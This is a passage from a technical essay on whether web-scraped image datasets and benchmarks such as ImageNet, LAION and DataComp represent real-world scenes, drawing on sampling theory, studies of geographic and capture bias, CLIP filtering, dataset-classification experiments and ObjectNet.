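Effective robustness depends on the choice of standard test, though. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) trained some models on ImageNet and others on image-text pairs from Flickr. Each group looked more robust when the standard test came from the other group's data source. Shi and colleagues then predicted the score on shifted data from both standard tests at once. When they did the same with ImageNet and a LAION test for small CLIP models trained on LAION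 data, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero.

A defender of web data can accept this result and attribute CLIP's advantage to the breadth of its training images rather than a better way of learning, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also does. But the result makes robustness weaker evidence that a model is "open-world", because a test that is new to an ImageNet model can be familiar to CLIP. In these studies, "shifted" images differ from ImageNet but not necessarily from the rest of the Internet. For example, the pictures in ImageNet-A, one of the hardest tests, come from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and other websites.

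### Curating each language separately

If coverage is what matters, the next step is to widen the sample. *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this by including the non-English web, which most versions of CLIP discard.

Their method extends an earlier English one, MetaCLIP, Meta's attempt to turn OpenAI's brief description of its data collection into a public procedure. MetaCLIP starts with a list of 500,000 concepts from WordNet and Wikipedia and keeps an image-text pair only if the text mentions at least one of them. It then limits common concepts with a threshold *t*. If a concept has more than *t* matches, MetaCLIP keeps each match with probability *t* divided by the number of matches. With a threshold of 170,000, it would keep about 8.5% of the matches for a concept such as "cat" with two million, but all of the few thousand for "Taipei 101", including any that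 also mention "cat".

For Meta CLIP 2, Chuang and colleagues built a separate list of concepts for each language, using Wikipedia text in 329 languages and WordNets in 31. Software identifies the language of each text and searches the text only for concepts on that language's list. Otherwise the German word "mit", which means "with", would count as a mention of the university MIT.

The threshold also has to change with the language. If a language has only 100,000 pictures of cats online, a threshold of 170,000 removes none of them, and common subjects such as cats dominate that language's data. In the English data, concepts below the threshold account for 6% of all matches, so the team chose each other language's threshold to produce the same percentage.

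In trials with a small model, this last step made the most difference. An English-only version scored 67.5% on ImageNet. Adding the other languages with one merged list reduced the score to 62.1%, and separate lists with a single threshold gave 61.1%. Separate thresholds raised it to 64.7%, still below the English-only score.

Chuang and colleagues increased the number of training pairs by a factor of 2.3 so that the model would train on as much English as before. Adding the other languages still lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8% at the largest model size OpenAI had used, but raised it from 80.4% to 81.3% at the next size up. This fits the theory of Ge and colleagues, in which common and rare material compete only when a model isn't flexible enough to learn both.

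The model also learned things from the wider sample that it had not learned from English pages. With the same number of training pairs, its accuracy at recognising landmarks around the world rose from 52.8% to 65.8%, although the gains on household objects were much smaller. Landmarks are a favourable case because people everywhere photograph them and name them in captions.

On the web page for *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), the Meta FAIR team describes its material as "data from the actual world instead of just the English-speaking world". The method doesn't quite justify this. Hindi pages may well show more single burners than English pages, so adding them should help a model recognise burners. But the thresholds balance words in captions, not scenes in the world, and the 6% figure comes from English web data, not from a survey of what people see. The bias within each group remains, as it does with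 post-stratification by country.

### Training coverage and test representativeness

The coverage argument is about training, where it is strong. Suppose that a much larger web dataset raises model A's accuracy from 95% to 97% on stoves with ovens and from 65% to 90% on single burners. Its accuracy would then be 95.7% on a web test and 92.1% in the world's kitchens. The gap would shrink from 15 points to less than 4, even though web images would be as skewed as before.

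Making a test larger doesn't help in the same way. Another model that recognised 99% of ovens and 81.5% of burners would also score 95.7% on the web test, but only 86.8% in the world. Adding more scraped images to the test would not separate the two models. Scoring ovens and burners separately would, but a tester would first have to suspect that the difference mattered.

In Ge and colleagues' theory, minimising the average error on skewed data can produce the best possible model for the target population, even though that average is a biased estimate of the model's error there. Skewed proportions can therefore be acceptable in a training set that has enough examples of everything, but a test set needs the right proportions or known weights to correct them.

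The bias can hide progress as well as failure. For example, ImageNet scores alone don't show that training on WebLI-100B improved results for Telugu.

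## The case that no dataset can represent the world

A third view holds that neither more web data nor better photographs can make a dataset represent the world, because nobody has specified which scenes count or how often each one occurs. The two earlier arguments, by contrast, compare web images with "the world" as if it were a population of scenes with fixed proportions.

The title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book. In the book, the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers make the same mistake when they treat a benchmark such as ImageNet as a measure of general visual ability. ImageNet's creators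 described it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", but its categories seem arbitrary, ranging from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". Adding categories would help no more than adding rooms to the museum, because every selection reflects somebody's purposes and point of view. They conclude that "open-world, universal and neutral datasets don't exist".

This doesn't yet show that a benchmark score is wrong. Opinion polls are also finite and designed for a purpose, yet a good poll of a thousand people can describe a country. A good poll selects people at random from a defined population, while image benchmarks usually lack both a defined population and random selection.

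### No list of scenes

Researchers can't sample scenes the way a pollster samples voters, because there is no list of scenes to draw from. Goldman and Tsotsos define the target population as every image that someone could pass to the model, and the model's true accuracy as its average accuracy over all of them. Their example is recognising household objects in colour pictures 1,200 pixels square. Such a picture has more than 10<sup>6,000,000</sup> possible combinations of pixel values. Most would look like random noise, but a very conservative estimate of the number that a camera could capture is still 10<sup>400</sup>.

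Even with a list, the tester would need to know how often each scene occurs. A plain average over possible images gives a stove seen from inside a cupboard the same weight as a stove seen by the person cooking. Goldman and Tsotsos allow for weights that favour likelier images, or images on which a mistake would do more harm. But likelihood depends on the observer, as Torralba and Efros pointed out. In one kitchen, an adult looks down at the burners, a toddler sees the oven door, and a security camera records the same corner all day and night. No fact about the kitchen determines the right way to weight these views. The security camera's images would dominate if every hour of recording counted equally, but would be left out if only what people see counted.

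### Sample size and random selection

Goldman and Tsotsos also argue from the size of datasets. If the target population contained only 10<sup>20</sup> images, a billion of them would be one in 100 billion. But a small share proves little by itself. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup: if the cook has stirred it well, one spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot. If a model is right on 74% of the images in a population, a random sample of 1,000 would usually give a figure within 2.7 points of that, whether the population contained a million images or 10<sup>400</sup>.

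Meng's formula for the error of a sample average explains why:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *n* is the number of images in the sample, *N* is the number in the population, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the model's results, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *ρ* is the correlation between whether an image is in the sample and whether the model gets it right. Under random selection, this correlation arises only by chance and is typically about 1/√*N* in size. The population size then cancels out, leaving an error of about *σ*/√*n*. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that random sampling keeps *ρ* this small by design. Scraping images from websites does nothing to keep it small.

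Without random selection, Goldman and Tsotsos can only calculate a worst case. For any sample smaller than half the population, the mean squared error could be as large as *σ*², which is at most 1/4, or a typical error of 50 percentage points. A tester who guessed 50% without using any images would have the same guarantee, since the true accuracy can't be more than 50 points away. The bound doesn't depend on the sample size, so collecting more images doesn't improve it.

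Their next step is less convincing. They calculate that if *ρ* were 0.1, a tester would need half the population, or 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> out of 10<sup>20</sup> images, to get within about 5 points of the true accuracy. But this treats *ρ* as the same for every sample size, and Meng shows that a tiny sample cannot have a large *ρ*. For a model that is right half the time, a sample of a billion images out of 10<sup>20</sup> could not have a *ρ* above about 0.000003.

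In the stove example, one oven in 100 and one single burner in 1,000 got online, and the web test overstated model A's accuracy by 15 points, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.02. If both chances were a million times smaller, *ρ* would fall to about 0.00002, but the test would still be wrong by 15 points, because the error comes from the unequal chances of selection, not from how small they are. The useless bound therefore leaves the size of the error unknown, but it isn't evidence that the error is large.

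Such errors can be large in practice, as surveys of people show. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in India with figures from the national vaccination portal. The larger, part of a worldwide survey of Facebook users, typically had 25,000 responses, and its estimates were off by 37% on average. The smaller, more carefully designed survey had about 2,700 responses and an average error of 14%.

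*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds the false confidence that Meng described in state results from a poll on the 2024 US presidential election. The errors in Donald Trump's estimated share stayed within the usual confidence intervals in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but reached more than ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. These studies confirm the mechanism, but they don't measure how large the error is for photographs of stoves.

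### One task, three populations

Suppose a company wants to know how well model A recognises stoves. As before, it recognises 95% of stoves with ovens and 65% of single burners in ordinary photographs. The company could be asking about at least three populations, each with its own made-up proportions:

| Population | Assumptions | Model A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All households, with one ordinary photograph of each stove | 30% of stoves have ovens | 74% |
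| All photographs of stoves that people take, posted or not | Households with ovens take four times as many, so 63% of the pictures show ovens | 84% |
| Every view of a stove that a domestic robot records | Only homes with ovens buy the robot, but 90% of its views are from floor level, where the model is right half the time | 54.5% |

The model is the same in each row, and none of these figures is its accuracy "in the world". The 74% may look like that accuracy only because it weights every household equally, and a company that sells robots has no reason to use that weighting.

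"The Internet" isn't a single population either, as the 2011 comparison of scraped datasets suggested. Shirali and Hardt's *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* compared ImageNet with LAIONet, a version of it made from LAION's web images, and found that models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on LAIONet. The paper attributes the difference to how the images were chosen. ImageNet's selection depended on what the images looked like, which favoured simple, stereotypical examples, whereas LAIONet's search used only the captions.

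The choice of population also determines whether random sampling is possible. Nobody can sample at random from all the photographs on everyone's phones. Researchers could choose addresses at random and visit the homes, at great expense. The robot is the easiest case, because its maker could record what the robots see, with the owners' permission, and pick frames at random. Goldman and Tsotsos give the similar example of a hospital, which can collect every X-ray it takes in a year and, if its X-rays change little from year to year, treat them as a random sample of its future ones. Applying the result to a neighbouring hospital requires the further assumption that its X-rays are similar. The lack of a list therefore prevents researchers from testing a vision model on "the world", but they can still test it on some narrower populations.

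### Testing for a named task

Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks "to evaluate concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks". Under sampling theory, the tester should also name the population. For the robot, the tester must decide which homes and rooms count, over what period, and which mistakes matter. The tester can then choose homes at random and take random frames from each. A thousand frames from one kitchen would be little better than a single picture, because they would all show the same stove. If people label the frames correctly, the tester can calculate a valid margin of error for the score in that population.

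The task also determines what score is good enough. Raji and colleagues cite an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff: 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat might want 99% or more. An average over many such tasks would hide this difference.

This advice is harder to follow for a model that thousands of companies will use for different things, because its developer can't sample all their populations. Raji and colleagues also suggest reporting results separately for different groups, which helps. If the developer reports 95% accuracy for stoves with ovens and 65% for single burners, each company can estimate its own accuracy from its mix of the two, and the result will be between 65% and 95%. But the robot's 54.5% is below that range, because the developer never tested views from floor level.

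Goldman and Tsotsos instead recommend that testers examine how a model reaches its decisions, such as whether it recognises a ship by the ship's own features or by the water around it. This could expose a shortcut that doesn't show in a test score. They object to another method, borrowed from hardware testing, because biased tests may reveal a biased selection of failures. The same objection applies to their own proposal, because testers still have to choose the images. For example, a model examined only in well-lit kitchens might appear to use sensible features and still fail in dark ones.

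### Rankings from general benchmarks

Defenders of broad benchmarks can accept most of this argument and reply that the benchmarks have worked anyway. Engineers often need to know which of two methods is better, not how accurate either will be in some population. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful for such comparisons.

A biased measure can be good enough for comparisons. A survey that overstates vaccination by the same amount every week will still show when vaccination rises. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a finding that a non-random survey of 250,000 people, the American part of the Facebook project, was no more accurate than a random sample of 10. *Big data, big problems* (2021) replies that the project's purpose was to detect trends, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one area. It puts the effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week for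 some important problems, including where to send resources.

The evidence from ImageNet is similar. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) concludes that ImageNet scores are poor estimates of accuracy on other image-classification problems, but that how they rank models is much more reliable. One of its sources, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order hardly changed. On an easier version of the new test, none of the 13 models with the best original scores moved by more than one place.

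Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much larger change in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset the size of ImageNet's training set, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 categories, but chose categories that ImageNet lacks. They selected the images from LAION-5B by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new dataset and tested them on held-out images from the same source. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets.

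This is strong evidence that progress on ImageNet was not specific to ImageNet. If its arbitrary categories had mattered as much as the museum comparison suggests, different designs should have done best on a dataset with different categories. But ImageNot's images also come from the web, so the result doesn't show that the rankings would hold for other kinds of image. The result also concerns designs that engineers retrain for each dataset. A company choosing between two finished models, like A and B in the stove example, needs to know which works better in its customers' kitchens without retraining, and in that example the web test ranked them in the wrong order.

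Even the ranking of network designs can change from one dataset to another. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compares 500 randomly chosen designs, each trained from scratch on several datasets. Those that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects but tended to do badly on a dataset of power lines, so a company that inspects power lines would have been misled if it had relied on ImageNet to choose a design.

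A ranking also cannot establish that a model is safe enough to use. Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to cases where someone must show that a failure rate is below a specific threshold. For equipment that operates only occasionally, the strictest level of one international safety standard allows one failure in 10,000 uses. The vision model ranked best of ten might still fail a hundred times as often.

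*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes another difficulty with models trained on web data. In the ImageNet era, competing designs usually learned from the same training images. Now each developer collects its own web data, and a worse model can rank higher because its data more closely resembles the test. The proposed remedy is to train every model further on the same examples for the task before comparing them. That would make the comparison fairer, but it would no longer measure zero-shot classification, which is much of the reason for using an open-world model.

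## How scraped images differ from what people see

Critics who say that scraped images misrepresent the world need evidence that *s*(*x*), a scene's chance of reaching a scraped dataset, varies a great deal between kinds of scene. Geographical differences are the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare a country's share of the pictures with its share of the world's people or houses. Differences in what people photograph, and how, are harder to measure, because nobody has counted the scenes they leave out.

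### Which countries the pictures come from

In an early count, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google (*No Classification without Representation*, 2017) used accompanying text and web addresses to work out where pictures in two popular datasets, ImageNet and Open Images, came from. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could place came from the US, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Per person, the US had more than 80 times as many of these pictures as India. In Open Images, they placed about two million of nine million pictures, of which the US accounted for 32% and six countries in North America and Europe for 60%.

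Researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures from their own communities for particular labels. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled the bridegrooms in these pictures "chain mail". For some labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America", people had trouble finding any picture from their community. More pictures from India would not fix that, because the problem is the list of categories. The Hyderabad pictures came from web searches, so they left out whatever people there don't post.

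The datasets used to train current models are much larger, and few of their pictures have a reliable location. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, therefore worked from the captions. They studied the English part of Re-LAION (a safer re-release of LAION-5B), DataComp-1B (about a billion image-text pairs, also from Common Crawl) and Google's Conceptual Captions 12M. From each dataset, they took up to a million captions mentioning each of 20 common things, including houses, kitchens, cars, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses.

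Place names are often ambiguous. "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in England and another in Massachusetts. The team resolved such cases in three steps, using a large language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model first picked out any place names in a caption. A program then looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places and their countries. Finally, the model used the caption and these matches to choose a country, or none. On 5,000 web captions hand-labelled by the researchers, the method had a precision of 0.91 (the share of its answers that were right) and a recall of 0.93 (the share of the right answers that it found). Another program discarded pictures that didn't show the intended subject, such as a portrait of people inside a house.

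Of the captions that named a place, 48.0% referred to the US, the UK or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American ones. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and South America about a twentieth, so Africa is more under-represented relative to its population. The three datasets had similar patterns, and 12 countries were in the top 15 of all three. A country's share of the captions correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). In Re-LAION, the correlation with population was only 0.26.

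Large economies have more cars and hotels, so the link with wealth doesn't establish bias by itself. For eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues therefore found real-world figures for each country, such as its number of households or the length of its coastline. They called a country under-represented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its share of the real total, and over-represented if it was at least one and a half times that share. This amounts to estimating *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), the ratio the critics need, for each country.

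In Re-LAION, an average of 33.8% of countries were under-represented and 32.4% over-represented, leaving about a third near their real share. For houses, 47.5% were under-represented and 14.5% over-represented. The US was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented. Some comparisons are rough, since a country's average elevation, for example, is a poor substitute for a count of its mountains. The percentages also give a tiny country the same weight as India and don't show how far each country is from its real share. Still, these figures are the most direct evidence that selection varies strongly by place.

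The pattern changes with the language of the captions. South America accounts for 26.4% of the places named in Re-LAION's Spanish captions, compared with 1.8% in the English ones. Japanese, Greek and Hindi captions referred mostly to countries where people speak those languages. This supports the Meta CLIP 2 developers' decision to include the non-English web, although Europe still had the largest share of the Spanish captions, at 40.9%.

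All these figures depend on captions that name a place, and most captions don't. The share that names no place ranges from 55.1% in Re-LAION to 58.0% in Conceptual Captions. In Re-LAION, it is about 20% for flags but 83% for kitchens and 85% for living rooms, so the evidence is weakest for the insides of homes. Captions from some countries may also be more likely to name a place. If American estate agents name the town in every listing, while people in Lagos rarely name the city when they caption photos of their kitchens, the method will overstate the American share. If people mostly name places when they travel, the method could understate that share.

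### What people choose to photograph

A dataset could have the right number of pictures from every country and still misrepresent what each country looks like. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the captions Basu and colleagues studied, but its pictures are less varied. They mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges, while the pictures of Mexico cover more subjects, including the police and migrants. Neither set is likely to resemble what people in those countries see every day.

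*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) attributes the bias of scraped images to the motives of people who post pictures. According to the paper, they want to show something exciting or unusual, or to attract attention, and have little reason to post anything mundane. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but it compares scraped pictures with ones that people took on request. The stoves in GeoDE's requested pictures look more used than those in ImageNet's scraped ones and are more varied, with single and two-burner models as well as large ones. One would expect this if sellers photograph stoves when they are new and proud owners clean them first.

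GeoDE gives a less realistic picture of how objects usually appear, because its instructions asked for good light and an unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the picture. Web photographers often follow similar rules without instructions. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) explains *capture bias*, the usual name for the effects of the camera and of the photographer's preferences, including viewpoint and lighting. According to the survey *Salient Object Detection* (2014), its most common form is the tendency to put objects near the middle of the picture. Someone looking for a kettle in a kitchen may first see it at the edge of their view, half hidden behind a saucepan. Before photographing it, they would usually move closer and point the camera at it.

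Cameras often store their settings in the image file, which gives some evidence about lighting. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, searched 13 vision datasets for these settings and found the shutter speed, aperture and light sensitivity of 44.7 million pictures. Between 50% and 80% of the pictures were taken on automatic settings, so most are probably well exposed. The settings also suggest that people took most of them in well-lit places.

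Nobody can calculate how large this bias is, because there is no matching record of the light in which people see things. The 44.7 million pictures are also less than a twentieth of those the researchers downloaded. Only 1.4% of the LAION-400M pictures had all three settings, compared with 61.6% in one Flickr dataset, because pictures from general web pages rarely keep the data. Pictures without all three settings could be quite different from those with them.

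Datasets also go out of date. Most of ImageNet's pictures are from before 2009, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that its mobile phones are mostly old designs. Those pictures may once have been a reasonable sample, but the phones people use now look different.

The objects and backgrounds in pictures depend heavily on the website the pictures come from. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) compared a million pictures from each of three datasets: YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and Conceptual Captions and DataComp, which come from web pages in general. The study used software to identify objects and write captions. YFCC had more outdoor scenes and groups of people, and the most kinds of object per picture. DataComp had the fewest kinds of object per picture, and it had many products on plain backgrounds and many logos and other graphics. Conceptual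 Captions fell between the two.

Zeng and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that people use Flickr for personal photographs and landscapes, while ordinary web pages contain a lot of advertising. Yang and colleagues' description of Internet images as "photogenic" and "object-centric" therefore combines two different biases. "Object-centric" fits DataComp much better than YFCC, whose pictures are often cluttered. DataComp's plain backgrounds are clearly unrealistic, since objects such as kettles in kitchens aren't surrounded by empty white space.

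### How curators narrow the selection

Some of DataComp's characteristics come from how its builders chose the pictures. They kept pictures that resembled ImageNet's and pictures that CLIP rated as a good match for their text. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first rule favoured pictures of single objects and the second favoured pictures with writing in them.

Shirali and Hardt studied a similar effect in ImageNet. They built a comparison dataset, LAIONet, by searching 400 million LAION pairs for captions that contained the name of an ImageNet category and were close in meaning to its dictionary definition. The second condition kept captions about the Puma brand out of the category for the animal. Nobody chose pictures by their appearance, although software removed the few that had the category's name written in them. LAIONet contains 822,000 pictures in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

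Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. LAIONet's pictures don't seem to be harder in general, since CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only 2% between the two datasets, but they are more varied. Shirali and Hardt compared pictures within each category using the cosine similarity of their CLIP image vectors. In almost two-thirds of the categories, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. The models also tended to do worst in the categories where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

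The proposed explanation is that ImageNet's workers saw the pictures before accepting them. Let *p*(*x* | *t*) be the probability that a web picture with caption *t* looks like *x*. A curator who chooses by caption alone has no way to prefer one appearance to another, so the chosen pictures still follow *p*(*x* | *t*). If the curator sees the picture as well, and accepts it with probability *c*(*x*, *t*), the chosen pictures follow

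*c*(*x*, *t*) *p*(*x* | *t*) / *C*(*t*)

where *C*(*t*) is the average chance of acceptance for that caption. This has the same form as the relation between scraped images and the world, with the curator's choice in place of *s*(*x*). Suppose two pictures have the caption "our new kettle". In one the kettle stands alone on a counter, and in the other it is half hidden by dishes. A caption search treats them equally, but workers who have to confirm quickly that a picture shows a kettle are more likely to accept the first. ImageNet's instructions told workers to accept partly hidden objects, which may have reduced this preference without removing it.

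Shirali and Hardt tested the explanation in three ways. The first test used ImageNetV2, the 2019 replication of ImageNet's test set, which comes in three versions. In these versions, an average of 73%, 85% and 93% of workers, respectively, had agreed that a picture belonged in its category. The versions with lower agreement had more varied pictures and resembled LAIONet more closely.

The other two tests used original Flickr captions, which other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's pictures. Some captions fitted their picture's category so poorly that, on average, about 200 or more other categories were a better match. A search of the text alone would probably not have put those pictures in their categories. For each recovered caption, Shirali and Hardt then took the LAION picture with the most similar caption. Although the captions were nearly equivalent, the LAION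 pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the categories.

Shirali and Hardt recommend choosing pictures by a short text when a dataset needs variety. This reduces the curator's influence, but it doesn't change which pictures people posted with that text. LAIONet's pictures were also partly selected by appearance, because they had all passed LAION's CLIP filter. They suggest that the frequency of each category in LAIONet reflects its natural distribution on the web "and likely worldwide". The claim about the web is plausible, but the geographical evidence is a strong reason to doubt the worldwide claim.

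*Who's in and who's out?* studies the same filter by repeating DataComp's CLIP filtering on 12.8 million pairs and keeping the 30% with the highest similarity scores. A filter that treated all groups alike would have kept about 30% of each. In a sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% had English text, and 48% of those passed. Filtering would therefore raise the English share to about 57%, while only about 20% of the pairs in other languages would pass. Of those, pairs in western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French passed most often.

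The filter also favoured some websites over others. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 points above the next. The country domains with the highest pass rates were mostly Western, and those with the lowest were mostly non-Western. In another sample, software detected a single face in about 11,000 of the pictures and classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female. After filtering, the difference was 63.9%. The researchers call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes more of what was already scarce. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity words.

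The effect doesn't hold for every group. When the researchers grouped faces by how CLIP represents race, pictures in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often, although the White group was by far the largest. Software estimated these groups, so they may be wrong for individual people. Differences in pass rates could also come from the captions, since some kinds of website may describe their pictures more carefully. English captions did well, as expected given that CLIP learned mainly from English text, and the gap between Western and other countries was smaller among them. Whatever the cause, the pictures that didn't pass are missing from the dataset.

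The effects of successive selection steps multiply. In the stove example, people were ten times as likely to post a photo of an oven as one of a single burner. Suppose that the ovens appear mainly on pages that pass the filter 48% of the time, and the burners on pages that pass 20% of the time. An oven would then be 24 times as likely as a burner to reach the final dataset, and ovens would make up 91% of its stoves instead of 81%.

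### Whether a classifier can tell datasets apart

Researchers can also compare datasets without deciding in advance which differences to look for. They mix pictures from several datasets, train a classifier to predict which dataset each one came from, and test it on new pictures. If the datasets were random samples of the same population, no classifier could do better than chance. Torralba and Efros introduced this game, "Name That Dataset", in 2011 with 12 datasets, including Caltech 101, PASCAL and ImageNet.

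Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with much larger datasets that researchers had hoped would be less biased. They trained a neural network on a million pictures each from YFCC, Conceptual Captions and DataComp. It identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty volunteers with a machine learning background averaged 45.4%, even though they could look through as many labelled examples as they liked. As a check, Liu and He also divided YFCC at random into three sets. A network could memorise which training picture belonged to which set, but on new pictures it did no better than chance.

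Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible combinations of three datasets from a group of six. The four exceptions were the combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same web archive and went through similar CLIP filters. This is further evidence that each way of collecting pictures leaves its own bias.

The classifier's accuracy could come from what the pictures show or from technical traces such as compression. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise or reduced their resolution, and the network still did well. Zeng and colleagues went further by removing most of the information from each picture and training a new classifier on what remained:

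| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| A one-sentence caption written by software | 63.8% |
| Names and positions of detected objects | 61.9% |
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that classifiers depend mostly on a trace that Liu and He had missed. Datasets contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint patterns. They made 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Three networks that they had trained to recognise the datasets each classified between 746 and 831 of the textures as DataComp. In another experiment, they used software to raise the resolution of DataComp pictures without changing what they showed. A classifier could tell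 the originals from the new versions 95.4% of the time.

To compare content alone, the researchers converted the pictures into vectors with DINOv2, a model that produces similar vectors for pictures of similar things. They then had software sort the vectors into three groups without using dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of the pictures, so the researchers concluded that the datasets differ much less in content than the earlier results suggested.

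Their experiments are good evidence that 84.7% is too high a measure of how much the datasets differ in content, but 47% is probably too low. Sorting without labels groups pictures by whatever differs most among them, perhaps whether they show people, landscapes or products. If every dataset contains all three, the groups will match the datasets poorly even if the proportions differ a lot. Image size also doesn't easily explain the caption results, because a caption such as "a mug on a white background" contains no trace of resizing. Even Saleknia and Sabokrou found recognisable themes among the pictures that their method grouped correctly: people, clothing and interiors in Conceptual Captions, products in DataComp, and outdoor scenes in YFCC.

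Like the 2011 comparison, these experiments can't detect a bias that all scraped datasets share. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared scraped pictures with commissioned ones, and found that a simple classifier could distinguish the commissioned dataset, GeoDE, from GeoYFCC, a selection of Flickr pictures from many countries, with 96.3% accuracy. This result gives Yang and colleagues, who cite the GeoDE paper, less support than it may seem to, because the classifier was almost as accurate, at 96.1%, at distinguishing GeoDE from Dollar Street. Neither of those datasets is scraped, so a classifier can score this high without any difference due to scraping.

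Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets also contain different objects and, in GeoYFCC's case, different proportions of each region, so they plotted pictures of the same object from the same region. GeoDE and GeoYFCC still looked very different, while GeoDE and Dollar Street overlapped much more, though not for every object (stoves in the Americas were one exception). This is better evidence that scraping matters than the 96.3% figure. But it is still an impression from two-dimensional plots of much more complex data, and technical traces could also explain the difference, since GeoDE's contributors all took their pictures with the same company's app.

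Even a perfect version of the test couldn't show which dataset is closer to the world. Suppose a classifier receives equal numbers of pictures from two datasets with distributions *Q*₁ and *Q*₂. The best accuracy it can reach is

½ + ¼ Σ |*Q*₁(*x*) − *Q*₂(*x*)|

where the sum covers every kind of picture. Exchanging the two datasets leaves the result unchanged, and *P*(*x*), the distribution in the world, doesn't appear in it. If 81% of the stoves in one dataset have ovens and 30% of those in the other do, a classifier that sees only the type of stove can reach about 76%. It would reach the same figure whether the true share of ovens in the world's kitchens was 30%, 81% or something else.

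The commissioned dataset, GeoDE, is not necessarily closer to what people see than scraped images are. It has about as many pictures from Europe as from Africa, though Africa has roughly twice as many people, and its contributors had to make each object clearly visible. Deciding which dataset is closer requires figures from outside both, like the household counts that Basu and colleagues used for houses. No such figures exist for how often people see a kettle from above, in poor light or behind the dishes.

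## Whether benchmark scores carry over to images that were not scraped

Researchers can test whether unusual views matter to a model without knowing how common those views are. They can have people photograph kettles from above, or kettles lying on their sides, and compare the model's accuracy on these pictures with its accuracy on scraped ones. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues did this for 313 kinds of household object. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead tested whether the models that do best on ImageNet also do best at practical jobs such as diagnosing crop diseases.

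### Household objects in random poses

Barbu and colleagues recruited 5,982 people through Mechanical Turk to photograph things in their own homes. Each worker picked an object they owned from a list of ten names. The instructions specified a randomly chosen room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), viewpoint (from above, from the side or halfway between) and rotation (one of 50). The worker's phone played an animation of a plain box turning into the required position, then drew the box over the camera's view so that they could line the object up with it. Workers saw almost no example pictures, because an example might have made them look for a typical object. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures. Many of the rejected ones were photographs of screens, from workers who didn't have the object.

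The random choices keep a model from benefiting from shortcuts. Suppose that 60% of the pillows in scraped pictures are in bedrooms, but only 2% of the kettles are. A model can learn that a bedroom in the background raises the odds of a pillow over a kettle by a factor of 30. It would then need very strong evidence from the object's shape to recognize a kettle on a bed. In ObjectNet, about a quarter of the kettles and a quarter of the pillows are in bedrooms, so the room gives no information about the object. Random rotation likewise removes regularities such as the mug handles that Torralba and Efros kept finding on the right.

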